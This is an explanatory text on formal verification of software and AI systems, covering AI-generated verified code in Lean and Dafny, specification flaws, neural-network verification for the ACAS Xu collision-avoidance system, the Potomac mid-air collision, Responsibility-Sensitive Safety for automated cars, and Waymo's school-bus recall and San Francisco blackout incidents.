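Ordinary software can also invalidate a world model. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, used Claude to produce lean-zip, a verified version of the widely used compression library zlib. The work took about two months and 660 sessions, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The main theorem states that compressing any data below a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original.

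*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attempt to break the program. The blogger removed the theorems and had another Claude agent test the code without telling it that the code was verified. The agent ran the program on more than 105 million deliberately awkward inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere.

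One bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could have its contents listed as several exabytes long, and the program crashed when it tried to allocate that much space.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory. It held that sum in 64 bits, so the count restarted from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the machine recorded the sum, 2⁶⁴ + 23, as 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but allowed the program to write far more. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time. A proof about lean-zip could not have revealed it, because the runtime belongs to the trusted base.

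### How well AI writes verified programs

Most software projects can't devote eleven person-years to proof. AI might reduce that work, but it has to produce more than the code.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The program adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n, and its specification is that the result s equals n(n + 1)/2. It starts with i = 0 and s = 0, then repeatedly raises i by 1 and adds the new i to s until i reaches n. The verifier cannot try every n, so the program's author also has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass, in this case s = i(i + 1)/2.

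1. At the start both sides are 0.
2. If the invariant holds before a pass, then after it s is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. That is the invariant for the new value of i.
3. When the loop ends, i = n, so s = n(n + 1)/2.

For a loop this simple the invariant is easy to guess. In larger programs, finding good invariants is much of the work.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how well AI can generate a program from a formal specification together with a proof that the program meets it, a task called *vericoding*. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages: Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which verifies Rust programs. They ran nine models on the specifications that passed quality checks. A model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

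| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its programs use fixed-size integers, which can overflow, as happened in Lean's runtime. The low score for Lean is more surprising, given how well AI proves mathematical theorems in it. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the Lean proofs in the models' training data were mostly about mathematics rather than code.

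Results improved quickly in 2026. On Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, *WybeCoder* (2026) raised the success rate from 15% to 55%. The AxDafny system, which lets a model revise its work up to 20 times, produced verified solutions to 56% of 250 competitive programming problems. GPT-5.5 solved 12%, but with only one attempt at each.

Whole software packages are harder because the proofs in different files depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 packages to write and verify in Lean, with 90 minutes for each. GPT-5.5, at a very high effort setting, completed 27, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 2. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the specifications, but any left unproved may hide a bug. The unproved ones usually depended on a few facts about the whole package that the agent had not discovered. Stronger models have come out since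 August, so these scores are probably out of date.

AI can also prove many of the theorems used to verify seL4. GPT-4 earlier proved 27% of one selection. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model small enough to run on local machines, and it proved 52% of a different selection. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, reports up to 78% on a third. These percentages overstate how much of the kernel project AI could have done alone, since people had already worked out what to prove. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also gave their model the relevant definitions and supporting lemmas.

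*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger project, in which a supervised coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of new security software, including encryption and secure communication. A verifier confirmed 49,280 claims about the code. Supervising the agent cost between a twentieth and a fortieth of what verification by hand would have. The proofs still missed several critical defects.

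### Does the specification say what the user wanted?

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The verifier will correctly approve it. The user forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and there are several ways to get the repair wrong:

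- If the output must only have the same length as the input, the program can answer every list of three numbers with 0, 0, 0.
- If, in addition, every number in the input must appear in the output and vice versa, the program can turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 1, 3. The right answer is 1, 3, 3.
- If every number must appear equally often in the input and the output, only the correctly sorted list is left.

Even the last version sets no limit on running time. A program could meet it by trying every arrangement of the list until it reached one in the right order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so a computer that tried a billion a second might need 77 years.

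Breen and colleagues encountered this problem when they converted their verified programs to Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Of the 127 programs for easy and medium problems, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. The conversion to Python caused some of the delay, but the specifications had generally not required efficiency, and the AI had chosen methods that were easy to verify.

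Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software is now turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. For example, a request to remove duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. Only the user knows which is meant, so the specification can't be checked against an independent answer.

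Experts are not reliable judges of specifications either. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", even though a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

An automatic check caught that error. It takes example inputs with their correct outputs and tests whether the specification accepts those outputs and rejects altered ones. This helps only if the examples are well chosen. The flawed sorting specification that accepts 1, 1, 3 would pass any test on a list without repeated numbers, because it accepts only the correct output for such lists.

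Lahiri also favours asking the user. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs and finds an input for which their outputs differ, and the user then picks the correct one. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small, however, and used short benchmark problems.

Lahiri's argument fits short programs better than large ones, because the unfinished packages in Vero show that proving large programs correct was still an obstacle in August 2026. But researchers have repeatedly found faulty specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet, which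 exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. This method cannot detect a specification that is too easy to meet. For example, the main theorem about lean-zip would hold even for a program that returned every file unchanged, though Morrison's program does compress files.

### Using the old program as the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues describe translating a program from one language to another, a task for which much of the specification already exists. Many organisations would like to move old C code to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. An AI writes the new program, and the verifier checks that it gives the same results as the old one. The specification also requires the new program to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do.

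The method carries over the old program's mistakes. If a payroll program has always rounded wages incorrectly, a faithful translation will too. Lahiri therefore thinks a reliable translation also depends on formalizing what the code was meant to do.

In some cases the old program has no defined behavior to copy. Take a C function that averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. If it uses signed 32-bit integers, the largest value it can hold is 2,147,483,647. When both inputs are 1.5 billion, the sum of 3 billion does not fit, and the C language does not define what happens next. The engineers can limit the world model to inputs whose sum fits, but then the guarantee will not cover other inputs. Or they can decide that the new program should return 1.5 billion, which means writing part of the specification themselves.

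## Aviation: avoiding mid-air collisions

The proofs about seL4 cover nothing outside the computer. A guarantee that two aircraft will not collide also has to cover the aircraft and their pilots, so it needs a model of the physical world.

Large airliners already carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS II. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates which may come too close. It first gives a *traffic advisory*, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "Climb, climb", which pilots must follow promptly.

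The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed a successor to TCAS II called ACAS X, with versions for airliners (ACAS Xa), unmanned aircraft (ACAS Xu) and helicopters (ACAS Xr, still unfinished). Its designers described the behaviour of aircraft and pilots with probabilities. A computer worked out in advance which advice best balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored the results in a large table for use in flight. In FAA simulations, ACAS Xa was 20% safer than TCAS II and gave 65% fewer alerts. Its technical standard dates from 2018, but no aircraft was using the system in service by January 2026, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

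Collision avoidance suits formal treatment unusually well because a few distances, angles and speeds describe an encounter, engineers know how aircraft move, and the harm is easy to define and count. For an accident report, MIT Lincoln Laboratory defined a *near mid-air collision* as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. About one in ten of these is an actual collision.

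### Working out which advice is safe

Checking the ACAS X table directly is infeasible. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the table divides the possible encounters into 29,212,664 regions, which produce at least half a trillion cases.

In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues avoided this problem by working out a *safe region* for each piece of advice without using the table. A safe region is the set of positions and speeds from which following that advice prevents a collision. Anyone can then compare the table's advice with these regions.

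Their world model contains two aircraft, each surrounded by a flat cylinder like a hockey puck that the other must not enter. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes how they simplified the geometry by viewing the encounter from the side, which leaves only horizontal distance and height. The model also includes assumptions about the pilot, such as reaction time.

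A simplified example shows where a safe region comes from. Two aircraft fly level at the same height, straight towards each other, closing at 800 feet a second. The system tells one pilot to climb. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds, and the aircraft then climbs at 25 feet a second.

1. The aircraft needs 4 seconds of climbing to gain 100 feet, so it needs 9 seconds in all.
2. In 9 seconds the distance shrinks by 9 × 800 = 7,200 feet.
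3. The aircraft must still be more than 500 feet apart at that moment, so the advice is safe from any distance above 7,700 feet.

If the pilot takes 8 seconds to react, the limit rises to 10,100 feet. Suppose the system assumes 5 seconds and gives its advice at 9,000 feet, but the pilot takes 8. The aircraft will pass only about 80 feet above the other one, even though the calculation was correct, because the world model had the pilot's reaction time wrong.

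The full theorem covers a whole encounter, in which the system may change its advice many times. Let L mean "the current advice is safe from here". As *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates it, the theorem is that if L holds at the start, no collision occurs after any number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The system keeps its current advice or issues new advice for which L holds.
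2. The pilot accelerates as the assumptions allow.
3. The aircraft move.

L plays the same role as the range from 18.5 to 21.5 degrees in the thermostat's proof. Every round preserves L, so it holds for the whole encounter.

The proof took hundreds of hours of human work. *Automating Geometric Proofs* later automated one laborious part, which was finding a formula for the safe region that a computer can evaluate directly.

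Jeannin and his colleagues then compared their regions with the advice of an ACAS X version under development, and found cases where the advice fell outside them. Such advice does not always lead to a collision. Their first model requires each piece of advice to prevent a collision by itself, but in practice the system might correct the advice a few seconds later. Still, the comparison identified particular situations that the developers needed to examine, which they could not learn from having half a trillion unchecked cases.

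The other aircraft is harder to model than the pilot who receives the advice. In the example above, if the oncoming pilot also starts to climb at 25 feet a second, the first aircraft gains no separation. The 2021 work on collision avoidance games therefore treats the encounter as a two-player game. One player follows the advice in good faith, and the other acts independently and may make matters worse, perhaps out of confusion. The other pilot's choices are thus a form of Knightian uncertainty.

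### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft to turn left or right. It looks up this advice in a table that takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks that approximate the table and together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft reach similar heights.

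Each network has 300 internal units and receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs and may misbehave on inputs between those tested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that covers the whole range.

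### How the verifier works

Each unit in these networks is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. So a unit is either on or off, and in either case its output is a linear function of its inputs. Once the on and off units are fixed, the entire network is linear, and the verifier can use standard methods to quickly find its largest and smallest outputs.

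Take a network with one input x and two units:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1).

The specification requires y to be at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 2. There are four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x from −1 to 0 | y = 0 |
| on | off | x from 0 to 1 | y = x, at most 1 |
| on | on | x from 1 to 2 | y = 2 − x, at most 1 |
| off | on | none, since x cannot be both below 0 and above 1 | – |

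The property holds in every possible case, so it holds for every input in the range, although nobody tested a single one.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

In practice, many cases are impossible, like the last row of the table, and a good verifier rules out many of them at once. Reluplex first lets units break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after it has tried to repair it five times. Once it had split about a tenth of the units, the resulting limits often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

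### What Reluplex proved

Katz and his colleagues checked ten properties. Two require that a network never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, in specified ranges of distance and speed. Both held for all 42 networks to which they applied. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of 45 networks, using more than four days of computing time in total, and timed out on the other four.

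Some properties did not hold, including the requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away. Reluplex found violations of it in 35 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault was in the specification. Another failure was due to an error in the network itself. Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's, confirming an error that simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

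These results were not quite proofs of the kind Lean checks, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It tracked the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### Safe advice and safe flights

All ten properties concern a network's response at a single moment. A network that never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead may still recommend a turn that is too weak. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a repeating cycle: the network gives advice, the aircraft turns, the positions change, and a moment later a network, often a different one of the 45, gives new advice. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with Jeannin's safe regions to check whether following the advice prevents collisions.

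Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran checked the full loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They divided the possible encounters into small cells and worked backwards from collisions, finding at each step which cells could lead there. A path back to an ordinary starting position might exist only because the cells were too large, so they made the cells smaller until they found encounters in which the original networks actually steered the aircraft into a collision.

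In one encounter from the paper, another aircraft approaches from behind. Over nine seconds the distance falls from about 4,200 feet to 2,300 while the networks recommend only a weak right turn, and then they switch to a strong one. Four networks are used within twelve seconds, so studying any one of them alone would not reveal the pattern.

Bak and Tran assumed that sensors are perfect, that one aircraft follows advice instantly and that the other flies straight. These assumptions make collisions easier to avoid, so a collision under them is a serious failure, although a proof of safety under them would have had limited value. The finding applies to an early neural network version and does not show that the table it imitates is unsafe.

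### How large a network can be verified

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. An annual competition tests them on standard problems, each with a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They found that 139 properties held and 47 did not. Some of these questions had originally taken days, and Reluplex had failed to settle others.

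The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. The networks varied enormously in size, and so did what the questions asked:

| Networks | Parameters in each | What the verifier has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is appropriate across a range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A photo keeps its label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness scale |
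| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | A photo keeps its label if between one pixel and all 150,528 change slightly |
| Learned safety certificates for simple machines | 1,000–4,000 | The controlled machine stays safe from every state the certificate accepts |

The figure of 138 million can mislead, because the questions about that network concern only tiny changes to particular photographs. Nobody has a formula for "this picture contains an aircraft", so researchers specify that the label should stay the same under those changes. Proving this doesn't show that the label is correct, or that it would stay the same for a different photograph. The ACAS Xu properties cover far more of what their networks may encounter, and researchers can specify them because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds.

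The last row of the table comes closest to what Bak and Tran examined, because it includes the motion of the machine as well as the network. These machines have only two to six variables, and three tools settled all 12 questions about them. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are also difficult to verify. Those in the competition had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them so that they could be verified.

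Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but it lowers the network's accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It labels 84% of them correctly, and for 66% a verifier can show that the label is correct and stays the same when the photograph is changed slightly. When the permitted changes are four times larger, the figures for a network of the same design fall to 57% and 35%.

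The verifiers also need checking. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no such errors. Bak and Doug Wehbe created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof certificate with every claim that a property holds. Even with a certificate, there may be a small gap between the proof and the network's actual behaviour, because many verifiers treat numbers as exact while the computer running the network rounds them.

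### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an airliner approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died.

The airliner carried TCAS II, but the helicopter had no such system. TCAS II gave the airliner's pilots a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but no resolution advisory, because it blocks those when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground. The pilots had learned not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy with a demanding approach. The NTSB concluded that the system had operated as designed and was ineffective because of its alerting rules and height limits. The NTSB's summary of the investigation, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, adds that neither aircraft had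 technology that could give effective alerts at that height.

Engineers chose the height limit to prevent false alarms, because at the time aircraft waiting on the runway could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes many of these alarms avoidable, but nobody had lowered the limit.

In the terms of Guaranteed Safe AI, the flight had left the operating domain of the resolution advisories. ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about 8 seconds earlier, but it has the same height limits, so it too would have given no instruction to climb or descend. A proof that all of its instructions are safe would have remained valid throughout the accident, because such a proof does not cover periods when the system gives no instructions.

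The rule "two aircraft must not come this close" is easy to specify. But pilots also need a system that does not interrupt them without good reason, and this second requirement created the gap. It is harder to specify because designers have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each collision prevented.

Below the height limit, the backup was air traffic controllers and the pilots' own eyes. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to notice an approaching aircraft, recognise the danger and move out of its way. Research cited by the NTSB found that, in daylight and at a closing speed of 120 knots, the chance that a pilot has seen the other aircraft reaches 85% only 12 seconds before impact. That night, the airliner's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision, and the helicopter's crew showed no sign of knowing they were about to collide.

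MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different equipment, assuming that pilots followed each new resolution advisory after five seconds. Allowing TCAS II to issue advisories down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 65%. ACAS Xa with the same 300-foot limit reduced it by more than 90%. Fitting ACAS Xr, the draft version for helicopters, reduced it by more than 50% without any change to the airliner's limits.

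The NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and study whether its height limits can safely be lowered. The existing proofs would not settle that question, because Jeannin's model contains two aircraft but no ground, so an instruction to descend from 300 feet could count as safe in it.

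## Driving: automated cars on public roads

A few distances, angles and speeds are enough to describe two aircraft on a collision course. City driving is harder to describe, because a car shares the road with pedestrians, cyclists, roadworks and ambulances, often only a few metres away, and has to recognise most of them in camera images. Driverless taxis nevertheless operate in several American cities. Alphabet's Waymo taxis passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were then adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

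Dalrymple and colleagues use an automated car as one of their examples. Its safety specification is a *rulebook*, a set of rules in which some outrank others. If "do not hit a person" outranks "do not cross a solid line", the car may cross the line to avoid a child. Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. A rule can also give a score, such as how far the car strayed over the line, instead of a yes or no.

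The world model is a set of scenarios covering the road, the weather, the other road users and the car's own parts. People could write these in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes with probabilities. A Scenic program might place a parked van between 20 and 40 metres ahead and have a child step out from behind it one time in ten. The example does not specify a verifier. Simulating thousands of scenes drawn from such a program only tests the car and does not prove that it meets the safety specification.

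The car still has to meet a smaller specification when it is outside the scenarios it was designed for. The main system might have to reach the destination without breaking any traffic rule, while the backup system only has to stop the car somewhere safe. The backup also needs a world model, but one that assumes less about the surroundings. Runtime monitors trigger the switch from the main system to the backup.

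### Specifying the whole car

In an automatic emergency braking system, a camera takes pictures, a neural network identifies the objects in them, and a controller applies the brakes. The obvious specification for the network is that it detects pedestrians correctly, but nobody has a formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian", just as nobody has one for aircraft. A camera with 1,000 by 600 colour pixels can produce 256^1,800,000 different pictures, a number with more than four million digits, so people can label only a tiny share of them for training.

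The distance between a car and whatever is in front of it is easy to define, so engineers can require that the car as a whole never hit an object in its path, then work backwards to what its perception network must do. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second (45 mph), responds within half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10 metres before braking and 50 while braking, so the network must detect anything solid in the road from at least 60 metres away. Misclassifying a pedestrian as a postbox at that distance would still meet the requirement, since the car brakes for both.

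This makes the specification manageable but the world model harder to build. To prove that the whole car meets the requirement, a verifier would need a model of how objects on the road appear in camera images, including in rain, in low sun and through a dirty lens. The verifiers that work so well on the aircraft networks can handle small changes to a particular photograph, which falls far short of covering those conditions.

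### A safe following distance

The best-known formal rules for driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), start from positions and speeds rather than camera images. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, presented them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

RSS requires that the car never *cause* an accident, and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. Its designers first rejected the simplest specification, that the car should never be in an accident, because a car can meet it only by staying off the road. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, a car has others on all sides and can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. The RSS requirement is one interpretation of the legal duty of care. It covers not hitting a car from behind, not cutting in recklessly, not insisting on the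 right of way, taking care where the view is limited, and avoiding an accident whenever that is possible without causing another.

The rule about hitting from behind becomes a formula for the smallest safe gap d between two cars in the same lane:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
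- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b is the *assured braking*, the deceleration that the rear car will at least achieve once it responds.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car allows for in the front car.

If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero. In one example, two cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 3 m/s², assured braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s².

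1. While it is responding, the rear car covers 10 metres, plus 0.4 because it may still be accelerating. Its speed rises to 21.5 m/s.
2. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another 21.5² / 8 = 57.8 metres.
3. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
4. The gap must therefore be at least 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

Comparing stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest at the end.

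The proof for a whole journey resembles the one for the thermostat. The gap starts out safe. Whenever it becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond within ρ and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the formula rules out a collision in the meantime. The same reasoning applies the next time. A car surrounded by others can work out its limit for each of them separately and obey the strictest, which keeps the calculation small.

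*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) describes RSS as a way of breaking safety down into conditions that a computer can check, more than as a way of driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes the RSS rules in a logic that handles both a controller's decisions and a car's continuous motion, and verifies that the rules are safe. The rules also suit a gatekeeper. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the safe gap determines when a backup controller takes over from an unverified driving system, and the backup hands control back only once there is some margin.

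### Where the numbers come from

The formula is exact, but its inputs come from the world model. If the road is slippery and the rear car's assured braking falls from 4 to 2 m/s², the safe gap grows from 43 metres to 101. The larger gap still allows for the front car braking at 8 m/s², since it may have better tyres or be on a dry patch of road. A modeller who assumes that the slippery road also halves the front car's braking gets 76 metres, but this adds another assumption that could be false.

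Suppose the rear car doesn't detect that the road is slippery, so it uses the wrong value of b and stays 43 metres behind the front car. In the worst case, it hits the front car, which has already stopped, at about 15 m/s (34 mph).

A cautious modeller might assume that the front car can stop instantly, as a car nearly does when it hits a fallen tree. The safe gap on a dry road is then 68 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that normal traffic could not flow at such distances. They want regulators to choose the values, because each is an assumption that a driver is entitled to make about other people. If the front car brakes harder than B, the car behind may hit it and still meet its specification, because it wasn't to blame. This is a reasonable way to share out responsibility, but it doesn't guarantee the passengers' safety.

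The cars also have to locate everything around them. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors aim for at most one death in a billion hours of driving, and propose to reach this with independent sensing systems that check one another. If two systems each make a dangerous mistake once in 32,000 hours, both will make one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. About 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test each system. This calculation is valid only if the mistakes are independent, but heavy spray can affect a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

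### What a million safe miles show

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate a safety claim based on testing with a car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in. They say that its failure rate is then probably less than one in a million miles. "Probably" is doing a lot of work here. If the rate is exactly one in a million and failures come at random, the chance of a clean million miles is

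(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

At 95% confidence, a million miles without a crash shows only that the car averages fewer than about three crashes per million miles. A car that averages two would still have a 14% chance of driving a million miles without a crash. Conditions may also change after the test. Dalrymple and his co-authors mention that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them.

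Measuring the rate of fatal accidents by test driving would take an impractical number of miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at an average of 30 mph. They expect society to demand that automated cars be a thousand times safer, which would mean one expected death per 30 billion miles. Driving that far at two million miles a week would take nearly 290 years. Strictly, the count should also restart whenever somebody changes the planning software.

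Companies therefore compare crashes that are common enough to count. In December 2025 Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92% (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)). Judging such a claim also requires the number of miles and the human baseline. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 such crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 8. With 95% confidence, the robotaxis' long-run average over that distance is no more than about 14, so luck cannot explain the difference, but a bad baseline could if the human drivers covered faster roads or drove in worse weather. The baseline may also omit many minor crashes that were never reported to police.

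A good comparison covers much that the RSS proof leaves out, including the sensors, the brakes, the remote staff and situations that nobody thought to model. But it is limited to the roads, weather and software of the miles driven, and to the harms that somebody counted. The RSS proof covers every combination of speed and gap in its model, however rare, and engineers can check new software against the rules before anyone rides in it.

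Uncounted harms matter in practice. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating others, such as disrupting emergency services.

### Passing stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and must stay stopped. This rule is easy to formalise as a requirement that a stopped car's speed remain zero while the signals are on. Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule in autumn 2025.

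NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of why a car could stop for a school bus and then drive on. The software had a feature to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had been there for some time without causing this behaviour. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicts what other road users intend, and the new predictions led the software to classify the stopped car as obstructing the bus.

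In Guaranteed Safe AI terms, the specification had two rules in the wrong order, and a change to the world model exposed the mistake. A rulebook would have stated the order explicitly. A verifier that checked the school-bus rule against every prediction the car might make could have found the conflict before the release. The 100 million miles of driving could not have revealed it because the cars were running older software.

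Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after the update.

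A case from 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A proof that the car always obeys the school-bus rule would not have prevented this, because the assistant was part of the trusted base and had just indicated that the rule did not apply.

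Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. So a car can be better than the average driver around school buses and still break a law that allows no exceptions. A company that reports only how its cars compare with the average driver will not reveal these violations.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect in the 2,895 vehicles it now covers. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry has not yet established why. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

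### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, including traffic lights. Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had a sensible rule for dark traffic lights, which was to treat them as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. This time, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the jams.

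This can happen suddenly. Suppose the assistants can answer 15 requests a minute. If 10 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 20 arrive, the queue grows by 5 a minute, so after half an hour 150 cars are stopped in the road and the next car to request help will wait ten minutes. A model of a single car contains no queue, so no proof about one car could have revealed the problem. A comment from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is hard to resolve if the system treats each car as independent.

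SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transport authority's account of a later hearing, records that staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking the road for firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's representative had earlier told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)).

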